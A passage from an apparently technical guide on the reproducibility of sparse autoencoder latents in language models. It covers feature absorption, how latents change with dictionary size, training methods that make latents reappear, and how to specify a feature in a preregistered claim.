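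Trying every combination would take too much computation, so they sorted latents by decoder cosine. On GPT-2, latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. On two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the threshold was about 0.4. A Gemma latent with a best cosine of 0.5 would therefore fail the usual 0.7 rule even though the other dictionary probably covers much of what it contributes.

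One latent in the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent fires, error is higher than elsewhere by 0.589 for the smaller dictionary and by 0.293 for the larger one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary. Adding those 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two dictionaries.

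With these numbers, Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one. The numbers don't imply that latents fail to survive a change of size, although they are sometimes read that way. If all 768 latents had carried over unchanged, the other half of the larger dictionary could still be entirely novel. A registrant whose claim will move to a larger dictionary needs to know how much of the smaller one survives, which these numbers don't measure.

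Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in a smaller one, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A six-latent dictionary can have one latent for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A nine-latent dictionary can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though it contains no new information and has no latent for "blue".

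To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

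Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. The evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is convincing. The evidence that latents can be broken down is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the parts it finds depend on its own size and sparsity, just as ordinary latents do. The study also covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

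### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a process, feature absorption, that would explain why a latent for Einstein contains a direction for words starting with a capital E. The word "short", for example, starts with S, so a dictionary with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" would fire both on it. The dictionary can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of the "short" latent and keep the "starts with S" latent silent on that word. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent.

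Merging the two latents lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1. Separate latents need two activations of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A merged latent with a decoder vector of length 1 needs a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. The error is zero either way, so the merged version has the lower loss. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent that can lower the error.

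Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 kept exactly the right decoder vector but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%, so the latent missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0.

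For language models, they used the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", each preceded by a few solved examples, and recorded the activation vector at the word. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations. In a layer-3 Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires), was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", and latent 1085 fired instead.

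The decoder vector of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first took the probe direction out of its decoder vector, removing the latent had no significant effect. So latent 1085 supplied the first-letter information, at least for this word.

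Their general test for absorption has four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter by training probes that may use only k latents, and add another latent as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. On each word, estimate how much removing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
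4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Step 1 separates absorption from ordinary splitting. In one dictionary's case of splitting, two latents divided the letter L into upper and lower case, and a registration could name both. Absorption leaves gaps in the main latent's firing that are hard to guess from reading the text on which it does fire.

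Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser dictionaries and the opposite in denser ones, and no dictionary matched the linear probe.

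The test probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position. But spelling is an unusually favourable case for absorption, since every word implies its first letter. A feature such as legal citation may have looser subcategories, so a registrant shouldn't assume the first-letter rates apply to it.

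### What later work adds

Later measurements support the main trend. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, grows as ReLU and TopK SAEs become wider and sparser. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts and distinguishes full from fractional absorption. Full absorption occurs when the main latents do not fire and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. Fractional absorption measures how much other latents contribute when the main latents supply only part of that component, so this measure also covers weak firing.

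More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often had less absorption than their reference SAEs trained on 500 million, although strict matches with the reference increased with data. Training longer can therefore make a latent easier to find again but leave the same gaps in its firing.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) measure splitting and absorption without a labelled concept. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, then distribute the energy of every latent in one dictionary over the latents of another, favouring pairs that fire together. If one latent splits into several that take over separate groups of inputs, each receives its share of the original's energy. In their simplified model of absorption, the fraction of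 energy that moves from the general latent to the specific one equals the fraction absorbed.

The fraction depends on which latent comes first. In two small dictionaries of equal size, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". The first sent 98.75% of its energy to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the second's total. A yes-or-no match would hide this difference. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same energy, so the fraction also depends on the other latents. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fraction doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

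Researchers also use "absorption" for different things. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it when a dictionary represents a whole family, such as several kinds of fruit, by one shared parent direction and drops the separate children. In their idealised model, k children are active at once, and each adds a part of size α to the shared direction. Coding every child separately gives no error but costs λk, where λ is the price of one active latent. Coding only the parent costs λ plus an error of α²k. The parent is at least as cheap when

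λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

In Chanin and colleagues' version of absorption, the child features remain and the parent feature stops firing on some inputs. A registration that predicts "no absorption" therefore has to define the term.

Zhang and colleagues also preregistered a prediction that failed. For 50 families of words, they measured the share of each family's words that had the same most active latent. They predicted that this share would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with an estimate of the threshold above, but the correlation was +0.41. Even if every word has its own latent, a family of K words scores 1/K, so small families automatically score higher. Their threshold estimate contained the factor K/(K − 1), which is also higher for small families. Once they controlled for family size, the correlation was close to zero.

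They reported the failure, developed a new measure based on decoder vectors, and finalized it before testing it on unseen families. The correlations were then −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another, controlling for family size. This second test gives good evidence for the new measure on Pythia-160M, the only model they tried it on. The failed first test shows why a registrant should, before setting a threshold, work out what score the measure would give a dictionary without the predicted structure.

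### How an absorbed feature passes a matching rule

Absorption can mislead a tester in two ways. First, the tester may mistake a specific latent for the general one. Let g be the direction for legal citations and s a perpendicular direction for the Supreme Court. If a latent for Supreme Court citations absorbs g with equal weight, its decoder vector lies halfway between the two, and its cosine with g is 0.707, just above a threshold of 0.7. If the new dictionary has no general citation latent, the tester may test this one and find that it doesn't activate on citations to any other court.

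The margin is very small, because if s has r times the weight of g, the cosine with g is 1/√(1 + r²), which falls below 0.7 once r exceeds about 1.02. In the cases measured so far, the specific part is much larger than the general part. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the general direction. Peng and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with "ab" whose decoder vector contained about 0.85 of an "ab" direction and 0.36 of a general "a" direction. If these directions are perpendicular, the latent's cosine with the general direction is roughly 0.36 to 0.39. A threshold of 0.7 would reject both latents, so this mistake is possible but probably uncommon.

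The other, more serious danger is that the general latent may keep its decoder vector and pass the rule easily, while specific latents fire in its place on many of the cases it used to cover. Suppose the registered claim is that a latent fires whenever a legal citation occurs, with "whenever" defined as at least 90% of citations. The counts below are invented.

| Type of citation | Citations | Old latent fires | New latent fires |
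|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Federal appeals courts | 250 | 230 | 30 |
| Other | 350 | 310 | 310 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 360 |

In the old dictionary, recall is 92% and the claim holds. In the new one, two more specific latents have absorbed most of the first two groups, and recall is 36%. Precision hardly shows the problem, falling only from 96% to 90% if the old latent and its counterpart in the new dictionary each fire 40 times outside citations.

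A minimum correlation between activations may not catch it either. If the old latent's 960 firings include all 400 of the new one's, and every firing has the same strength, the cosine between their activations is √(400/960), or about 0.65. For latents that fire rarely, the Pearson correlation is almost the same. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a general result for splitting. If a new latent keeps a share q of the old one's energy and fires on nothing else, the activation cosine is √q. A minimum of 0.5 therefore allows a latent to lose three quarters of its energy. Guaranteeing that it keeps 90% would require a minimum of about 0.95.

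Requiring the encoder vectors to match can help detect absorption, because the encoder vector has to change for a general latent to stop firing on specific features. In the simplest case, with perpendicular features of equal strength and no bias, the encoder vector of a general latent that does not fire on n specific features is the general direction minus those n directions. Its cosine with the original encoder vector is 1/√(1 + n), which is 0.71 for one absorbed feature and 0.58 for two. Real encoders have biases and features of different strengths, so the registrant should also measure recall.

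### Evidence that features survive a change of size

Peng and colleagues argue that the field has exaggerated how much latents change with dictionary size. They derive a "recovery principle" from the same hypothesis as their uniqueness theorem, described earlier. Under this principle, as SAEs get larger, they recover more of the model's underlying features, starting with the most common.

More exactly, let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active on an input. Let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features after the m most common. A dictionary with m latents and a nearly optimal loss is certain to recover feature i if

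pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so more features qualify. The theorem requires the right number of active latents, and no feature may always come with another. A separate version allows a parent feature to be active whenever one of its children is.

A registrant can't use the inequality to check a single latent, because nobody knows C or the true probabilities. The guarantee is also weak. If the probabilities fall as the inverse square of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of m. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the inequality guarantees. The theory predicts that a common core of features should persist but gives little indication of its size, so the case for a substantial core depends mostly on their three experiments.

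They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, which turn each text into a single vector. The first experiment measured what share of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 have matches in all five larger sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072. With a threshold of 0.7 on the cosine between decoder directions, 72.6% did on the Google model and 69.4% on the Nvidia model. With a threshold of 0.7 on the correlation between activations, 59.7% and 66.4% did. Chance can't explain this, since by the formula given earlier, the best of 131,072 random directions in the Google model's 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

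The second experiment used dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match at 0.7, depending on the pair of collections. At most 15% of directions matched in the baseline, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Some collections shared texts, so the lower end of the range is a safer guide for a tester who will train on entirely different text.

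In their third experiment, Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species to test whether a large dictionary can contain both a parent feature and its children. At every level, the average F1 score of the best latent was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some parents disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones. The next table follows the best latent for words beginning with "a" on the Google model and shows its recall for four groups of those words.

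| Dictionary size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain the pattern with a family of three features, such as pets, dogs and cats. If the SAE has one latent for the family, it learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent the parent and each child separately.

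The table also gives a real example of the danger in the invented count. At size 2,048, the "a" latent's decoder vector was still mostly the general "a" direction from the largest dictionary, with a weight of 0.92. A decoder rule would very likely accept this latent as the same one, although it had stopped firing on about three quarters of "ab" words.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the direction of the comparison. Peng and colleagues started with a small dictionary and looked for its latents in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues started with the larger dictionary. Both can be right, because a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents and still consist largely of new ones. A registered claim about a latent is therefore more likely to survive a move from a small dictionary to a large one than the reverse. If the registered latent comes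 from a dictionary of 131,072 latents and the tester trains one of 4,096, at most about 3% of the old latents can have a one-to-one match.

Sparsity matters at least as much. Peng and colleagues increased k with size, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the "a" latent no longer disappeared at medium sizes. They suggest that too small a k may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries have more absorption. Their finding that wider dictionaries have more absorption is also less surprising in this light, since they compared widths at similar numbers of active latents.

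Raising k isn't a free remedy, because in the GPT-2 experiments described earlier it made latents less likely to return under a new seed. Chanin and colleagues found lower precision in denser dictionaries. A registrant may therefore have to choose between a latent that fires on nearly all the right cases and one that is easier to find again, at least with ordinary TopK SAEs. (The next section considers nested dictionaries, which train general latents separately from specific ones.)

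The type of model is the biggest reason for caution. An embedding model's single vector for a whole text may be easier to divide into stable features than a language model's activations at each token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Until someone does, the 70% figure is a weak guide to what will happen to latent 5888.

Their matching criterion is also fairly lenient. They looked for the one-to-one pairing with the most pairs above 0.7. They required only decoder similarity or activation similarity, whereas Paulo and Belrose's strict rule also requires the encoders to agree. Common latents were more likely to persist, so the 70% average is probably too high for a rare latent.

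On balance, the new evidence undermines the claim that larger dictionaries simply replace general latents with specific ones. Peng and colleagues found over 100,000 parent-child pairs in their largest Google dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. But their table also shows that a general latent can lose most of its recall at sizes and sparsities that researchers might well use. A registrant can't tell in advance whether a particular latent will lose recall in this way.

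### Checks to run before registering

A registrant should train at least one smaller and one larger dictionary on the same layer, along with a same-size dictionary with a new seed. Without the new-seed dictionary, a latent missing from the larger dictionary could have disappeared because of the seed. Changing size and k separately takes more runs, but it shows which matters. If the latent loses recall in a larger dictionary at the same k and regains it at a higher k, the registration should fix k as well as size.

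Next, the registrant needs a few hundred labelled examples of the feature from text that the confirmatory test won't use. For each dictionary, they should record the recall of the best-matching latent separately for obvious subgroups, such as citations to different courts. Overall recall can be high even if the latent never activates on an entire subgroup.

On the examples the latent misses, the registrant should look for latents that fire in its place. A linear probe for citations can then be used to check whether the model still represents the feature on those examples and whether the replacement latents contain the probe's direction. The thresholds from the first-letter test are a reasonable start, but Chanin and colleagues chose them by inspecting data on spelling, so other features may need different ones. If the claim is about what the model uses, the registrant should also remove the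 replacement latents and measure the effect.

Finally, the registrant can train probes on one, two and three latents. If two latents detect citations much better than one, the claim should name both or give a rule for choosing the group. If a single latent detects citations well at every dictionary size, the registrant can reasonably make a claim about its recall. If its precision holds across sizes but its recall varies, the registrant can still predict that most of its firings will be on citations, without claiming that it fires on every citation.

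## Training dictionaries whose features repeat more often

A registrant can train the original dictionary with a method that makes its latents more likely to reappear in later training runs. The registrant has to choose this method before searching for a hypothesis, because switching methods after finding latent 5888 in an ordinary dictionary produces a new dictionary that may contain no counterpart to it. The later tester should use the same method, because researchers have mostly measured the gains in repeatability between dictionaries trained in the same way.

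### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the SAE's own weights. For a TopK SAE, the loss becomes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A latent that improves the reconstruction too little to pay for its weights shrinks towards zero. If the recipe holds decoder vectors at length 1, the decoder term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder.

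They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M from three seeds. With the penalty, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of latents collapsed, leaving 1,699 live at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose far less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

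Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they left that comparison for later work. The penalty raised the share of latents with a decoder match above 0.7 from under 10% to about 50%, but the starting share was unusually low. Lim and colleagues found matches in both partner runs for 64% of latents in ordinary Pythia-70M dictionaries half the size. A registrant should therefore try a smaller dictionary and longer training first.

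The penalty also seemed to double the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. Steering means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model generates text. Both rates exclude latents without a valid automatic description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary dictionary had one, but only 185 of 300 from the penalised dictionary did. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the second rate to 8%. A registrant would also have no usable starting description for over a third of the surviving latents.

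### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) start from a latent's alignment score, the dot product of its encoder vector e and decoder vector d. In the existing SAEs they examined, many latents score close to 1 and many others close to 0. To see why 1 is a natural value, suppose a single latent has to reconstruct the input h = cd, with no biases. The latent's activation is e · h = c(e · d), so its output is c(e · d)d, which equals h only if e · d = 1.

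Aligned training imposes this value on every latent. It trains a free vector u and computes the encoder vector from it:

e = u + (1 − u · d) d / ‖d‖²

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, aligned TopK dictionaries were more alike across two seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this gap but do not state its size. The method adds no setting to tune, and they report better reconstruction and almost no dead latents. They found one small disadvantage on Gemma, where ordinary SAEs with few active latents were slightly better at isolating an unwanted correlation to remove from a classifier.

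The gain in similarity may come partly from having fewer dead latents. The score averages over all latents, including dead ones, whose decoder vectors may still be close to their random starting values, so having fewer of them would raise the average even if the live ones repeated no more often than before. The constraint is also loose. If d is (1, 0), both (1, 0.5) and (1, 5) are allowed as encoder vectors, although the second has a cosine of only 0.2 with d. Aligned training adds so little overhead that it is worth trying, but a registrant should count strict matches among live latents before relying on it.

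The alignment score can also be used to check latents in an ordinary dictionary, with no extra training. In one Pythia layer, it had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched its nearest neighbour in a larger dictionary, so a score near zero is a warning that a candidate latent may not have a close match. The score can't give this warning in an aligned dictionary, because every latent there scores 1.

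### Anchoring latents to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, argue that dictionaries vary because decoder vectors are free to point anywhere, including in directions unrelated to the data. They build each decoder vector from a fixed set of points c_j instead:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j + r_i

The weights w_ij are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the points. The points are the centroids that k-means finds by dividing the activations into clusters and averaging each one. The small correction r_i, of length at most δ, improves the reconstruction.

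On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average cosine between paired decoder vectors was 0.927 for this design and 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of variance (89.3% and 89.5%). If the anchoring caused the gain, it would be the largest improvement available with almost no loss in explained variance.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the gain to a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, the weights start as an identity matrix and each decoder vector starts exactly at one centroid, so runs that use the same centroids start with identical decoders. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start and trained it on DINOv2 activations and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one pairing.

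| SAE and starting decoder | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most repeatable, and adding the archetypal constraint made it less so. In a separate experiment on Pythia, the archetypal SAEs had different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it had fallen to about 0.17.

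They also argue that the cosine overstates similarity when the average activation is large, because all the centroids then lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and subtracting the average activation reduced both to about zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

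The criticism of the starting point is convincing because it follows from the published pseudocode. The measurements cover only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, at default settings, so they do not show how much of the original 0.927 came from the shared starting point. They also do not challenge Fel and colleagues' other results. For example, on artificial collages of known objects, archetypal SAEs identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for standard SAEs. On text, however, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the method.

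A fairer test would compute new centroids for every run, using a new sample of activations and a new k-means seed. If the dictionaries still agreed, their common starting point would come from the data rather than a copied file. Until someone runs that test, a registrant can use shared centroids to make a latent easier to find again, but can't cite the resulting agreement as evidence that the latent reflects the model.

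### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary and also with only the first part of it, at several cut-off points. If ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss adds up the errors:

L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a strict order over all latents, without the random sampling that earlier nested methods used. Suppose two perpendicular latents remove 4 units and 1 unit of squared error. An ordinary SAE has the same loss in either order. An ordered SAE's loss also includes the error left after the first latent alone, which is 1 if the larger latent comes first and 4 if it comes second, so training favours putting the larger one first.

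Wang and colleagues prove that this nesting removes the arbitrary numbering of latents when the dictionary is unique apart from their order. That alone helps a registrant very little, because any matching rule already handles a change of order. Whether nesting changes which latents the SAE learns matters more. It should at least discourage absorption. If a general latent near the front left some of its cases to a specific latent further back, the error would rise whenever only the front part was in use, because the specific latent would be missing.

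The evidence on repeatability is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that ordering can improve consistency over Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. But when Song and colleagues compared seven designs on Pythia-160M, each at its most consistent setting, TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, above the Matryoshka version.

Gerasimov and colleagues had better results with HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k. On GPT-2 with 64 active latents, 72% of its latents were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for ordinary TopK. Its explained variance was slightly lower, at 0.876 compared with 0.892. Judging from their results at k = 32 and k = 48, lowering k in an ordinary TopK SAE until its explained variance matched would raise the share of stable latents to only about 58%. Among the nested designs, this is the best-documented gain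 for a registrant who can do only one training run.

They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, on the theory that unstable latents lie there. This reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues' other approach leaves the training method alone and combines its results:

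1. Go through the latents of several independently trained dictionaries, keeping each one only if its cosine with every latent already kept is below 0.7.
2. For each latent kept, count how many of the source dictionaries contain a match.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest counts.
4. Train it for about 2 million more tokens.

Even when built from a modest number of source dictionaries, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. On standard benchmarks, its average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Two measures of how cleanly researchers can remove a concept fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. An SAE built from the least repeatable latents did worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens.

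Training all the source dictionaries takes the most compute. Changing the order of step 1 can change which latents are kept, because matches do not carry over from one pair to the next. The registrant also needs fresh runs to estimate a reappearance probability, because step 3 selects latents for their good records and step 4 can move them.

A plain ensemble skips the selection. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, one version of which simply joins the latents of all the runs. If a latent has probability p of matching in one run, the chance that at least one of S independent runs contains a match is

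1 − (1 − p)^S

For p = 0.42 and S = 4, this is 0.89. The ensemble makes the latent easier to find but no more repeatable, and it gives the tester four times as many candidates to choose from. A registration that allows an ensemble should fix S and require the tester to report how many runs contained a match.

### The case for putting consistency first

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Without consistency, other groups can't replicate a finding about a latent, and researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. Consistency also matters when a laboratory publishes a dictionary trained on private data, because outsiders can't check the latents against that data. They add that researchers who use steering or unlearning already assume that the latents they target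 are well defined.

They respond to the view that SAEs are only a practical tool by pointing out that stable features make the tool more useful. They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured consistency between runs.

Song and colleagues' main evidence that consistency is achievable is the average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The average was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent. The 0.80 figure is somewhat favourable, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and Brzozowski and Chung found from the code that all the runs received their data in the same order.

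Song and colleagues also cite a theorem from dictionary learning. For n latents with k active at a time, there is a set of k · C(n, k)² examples such that any two suitable dictionaries that reproduce it exactly must agree, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. Their small artificial dictionary, with n = 16 and k = 3, would need 940,800 examples by this formula. They used 50,000 and the SAEs still recovered the true features, so fewer examples can be enough. But real SAEs never reach zero error, so the theorem doesn't explain the 0.80.

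### Repeating the same mistake

A more basic objection is that two runs can agree because they share a constraint, regardless of what the language model represents. If a recipe fixed the decoder vectors at the same arbitrary directions in every run and trained only the encoder, the decoder vectors would have a similarity of exactly 1 across runs, but their directions would have nothing to do with the model.

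Song and colleagues use agreement between runs as a stand-in for agreement with the true features, and in their artificial data it served as a practical lower bound. The fixed decoder shows that this bound does not hold in general, because it depends on the runs being free to differ. Fel and colleagues' comparison contains a milder example, in which the most repeatable method, an older technique called convex non-negative matrix factorisation, scored 0.933 for repeatability but explained only 55% of the variance.

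Independent starts remove only one kind of shared constraint. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs with different starts move closer together. Stabilisation is better evidence, but the runs still share a loss function and usually the training text. If the loss rewards absorption, two independent runs can learn the same general latent with the same gaps in its firing, and a third run would probably have those gaps too. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, a method by Marks and colleagues (2024) that trains several SAEs together to make them similar, so agreement between those SAEs can't count as independent support.

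Anyone who adds a weight penalty, an anchor or a nested loss should also test the new method on an untrained model, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with ordinary SAEs. If the dictionaries agree just as well there, their agreement on the trained model is no evidence that the latents reflect what that model has learned.

For claims about what the model uses, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether its effect is limited to that concept. Song and colleagues are right that a claim meant to hold beyond one dictionary needs a repeatable latent, but repeatability doesn't make the claim true, because a latent can appear in every run and still fail all three checks.

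### What to record about training

The registration should contain enough detail for a tester to repeat the training and to judge what agreement between runs would mean:

- **Method.** Give the SAE type, dictionary size, sparsity setting and full loss, including the weight of every added penalty, and archive the code. Published descriptions and code can differ, as the archetypal dispute shows.
- **Starting weights.** State how the encoder and decoder start, and which parts are the same in every run. Archive any centroids, along with the data and seed used to compute them.
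- **Data.** Name the training text, the number of tokens and any centring or rescaling of activations. Record the seed for the data order separately from the seed for the weights.
- **Resulting dictionary.** Report reconstruction error, the number of live latents with the definition of "live", and the share of near-duplicates.
- **Pooled or ensembled runs.** List every source run, including any left out, with the order of processing, the similarity threshold, the selection rule and the amount of further training.
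- **Evidence of repeatability.** Report how often latents match from independent starts, with the same figures for an ordinary SAE and for an untrained model.

The registrant should also check whether the chosen latent appears in dictionaries trained by an ordinary method. If it appears only with the special method, the registration should limit the claim to dictionaries trained that way.

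## Naming the feature in the registration

A complete training recipe lets a tester repeat the run, but it doesn't identify which latent in the new dictionary the claim is about, so the registration also has to name the feature. A registrant can identify it by a latent's number in an archived file, a stored direction, a response pattern on fixed texts, a written description, a group of latents, or an effect on the model's output. These names can lead a tester to different things, so whether the claim is true may depend on which one the registration uses.

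### A number in an archived file

The simplest option is to freeze the dictionary. The registrant deposits the trained weights with a cryptographic hash, names the latent by its number, and requires the tester to use the file unchanged. The deposit must also specify the model version, the layer, any centring or rescaling of the activations, and the activation function.

A tester can compute latent 5888 of a ReLU SAE from one row of the encoder matrix and one bias entry. For a TopK SAE, the tester needs the whole encoder, because the latent fires only if its value is among the k largest. With 32,768 latents and 768 dimensions, the encoder and decoder matrices have about 25 million entries each, or roughly 200 megabytes in total at four bytes per entry. At that size, there is rarely a good reason not to archive them.

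A registrant who uses an existing public dictionary also can't have shaped its latents to suit the test data, though they could still pick a latent after looking at those data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) tests hypotheses with an SAE trained earlier on an outside corpus, and treats that original training as the step that generated the hypotheses.

This name identifies the object more completely than any other, but it narrows the claim. With everything frozen, latent 5888 is a function that takes in text and returns a number for each token. If it fires on new citations, we learn that this one detector works, but not whether another training run would produce it or whether Pythia's later layers use it. A latent trained on a randomly initialised model might even pass the same test by firing on the "v." between the parties' names, since such a model still gives each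 token a recognisable activation.

If a company has built latent 5888 into a system that flags legal text, its users need to know whether that saved latent works on new opinions, and testing a retrained one would tell them little. A registrant should limit the claim to the frozen latent only if the conclusion is about that detector, but should archive the dictionary in every case, because any comparison with a later dictionary needs the original. A registrant who freezes the latent can still make a claim about what the model uses, but has to test it separately by removing the latent's contribution and measuring the effect.

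A frozen dictionary is much less useful once the model changes, because the encoder vector is defined in the coordinates of one model's activations. The tester can still multiply the vector by the activations of a separately trained model of the same width, but the coordinates mean something else there. A fine-tuned version of the original model may keep nearly the same coordinates, but the tester would have to check.

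### A direction or a response pattern

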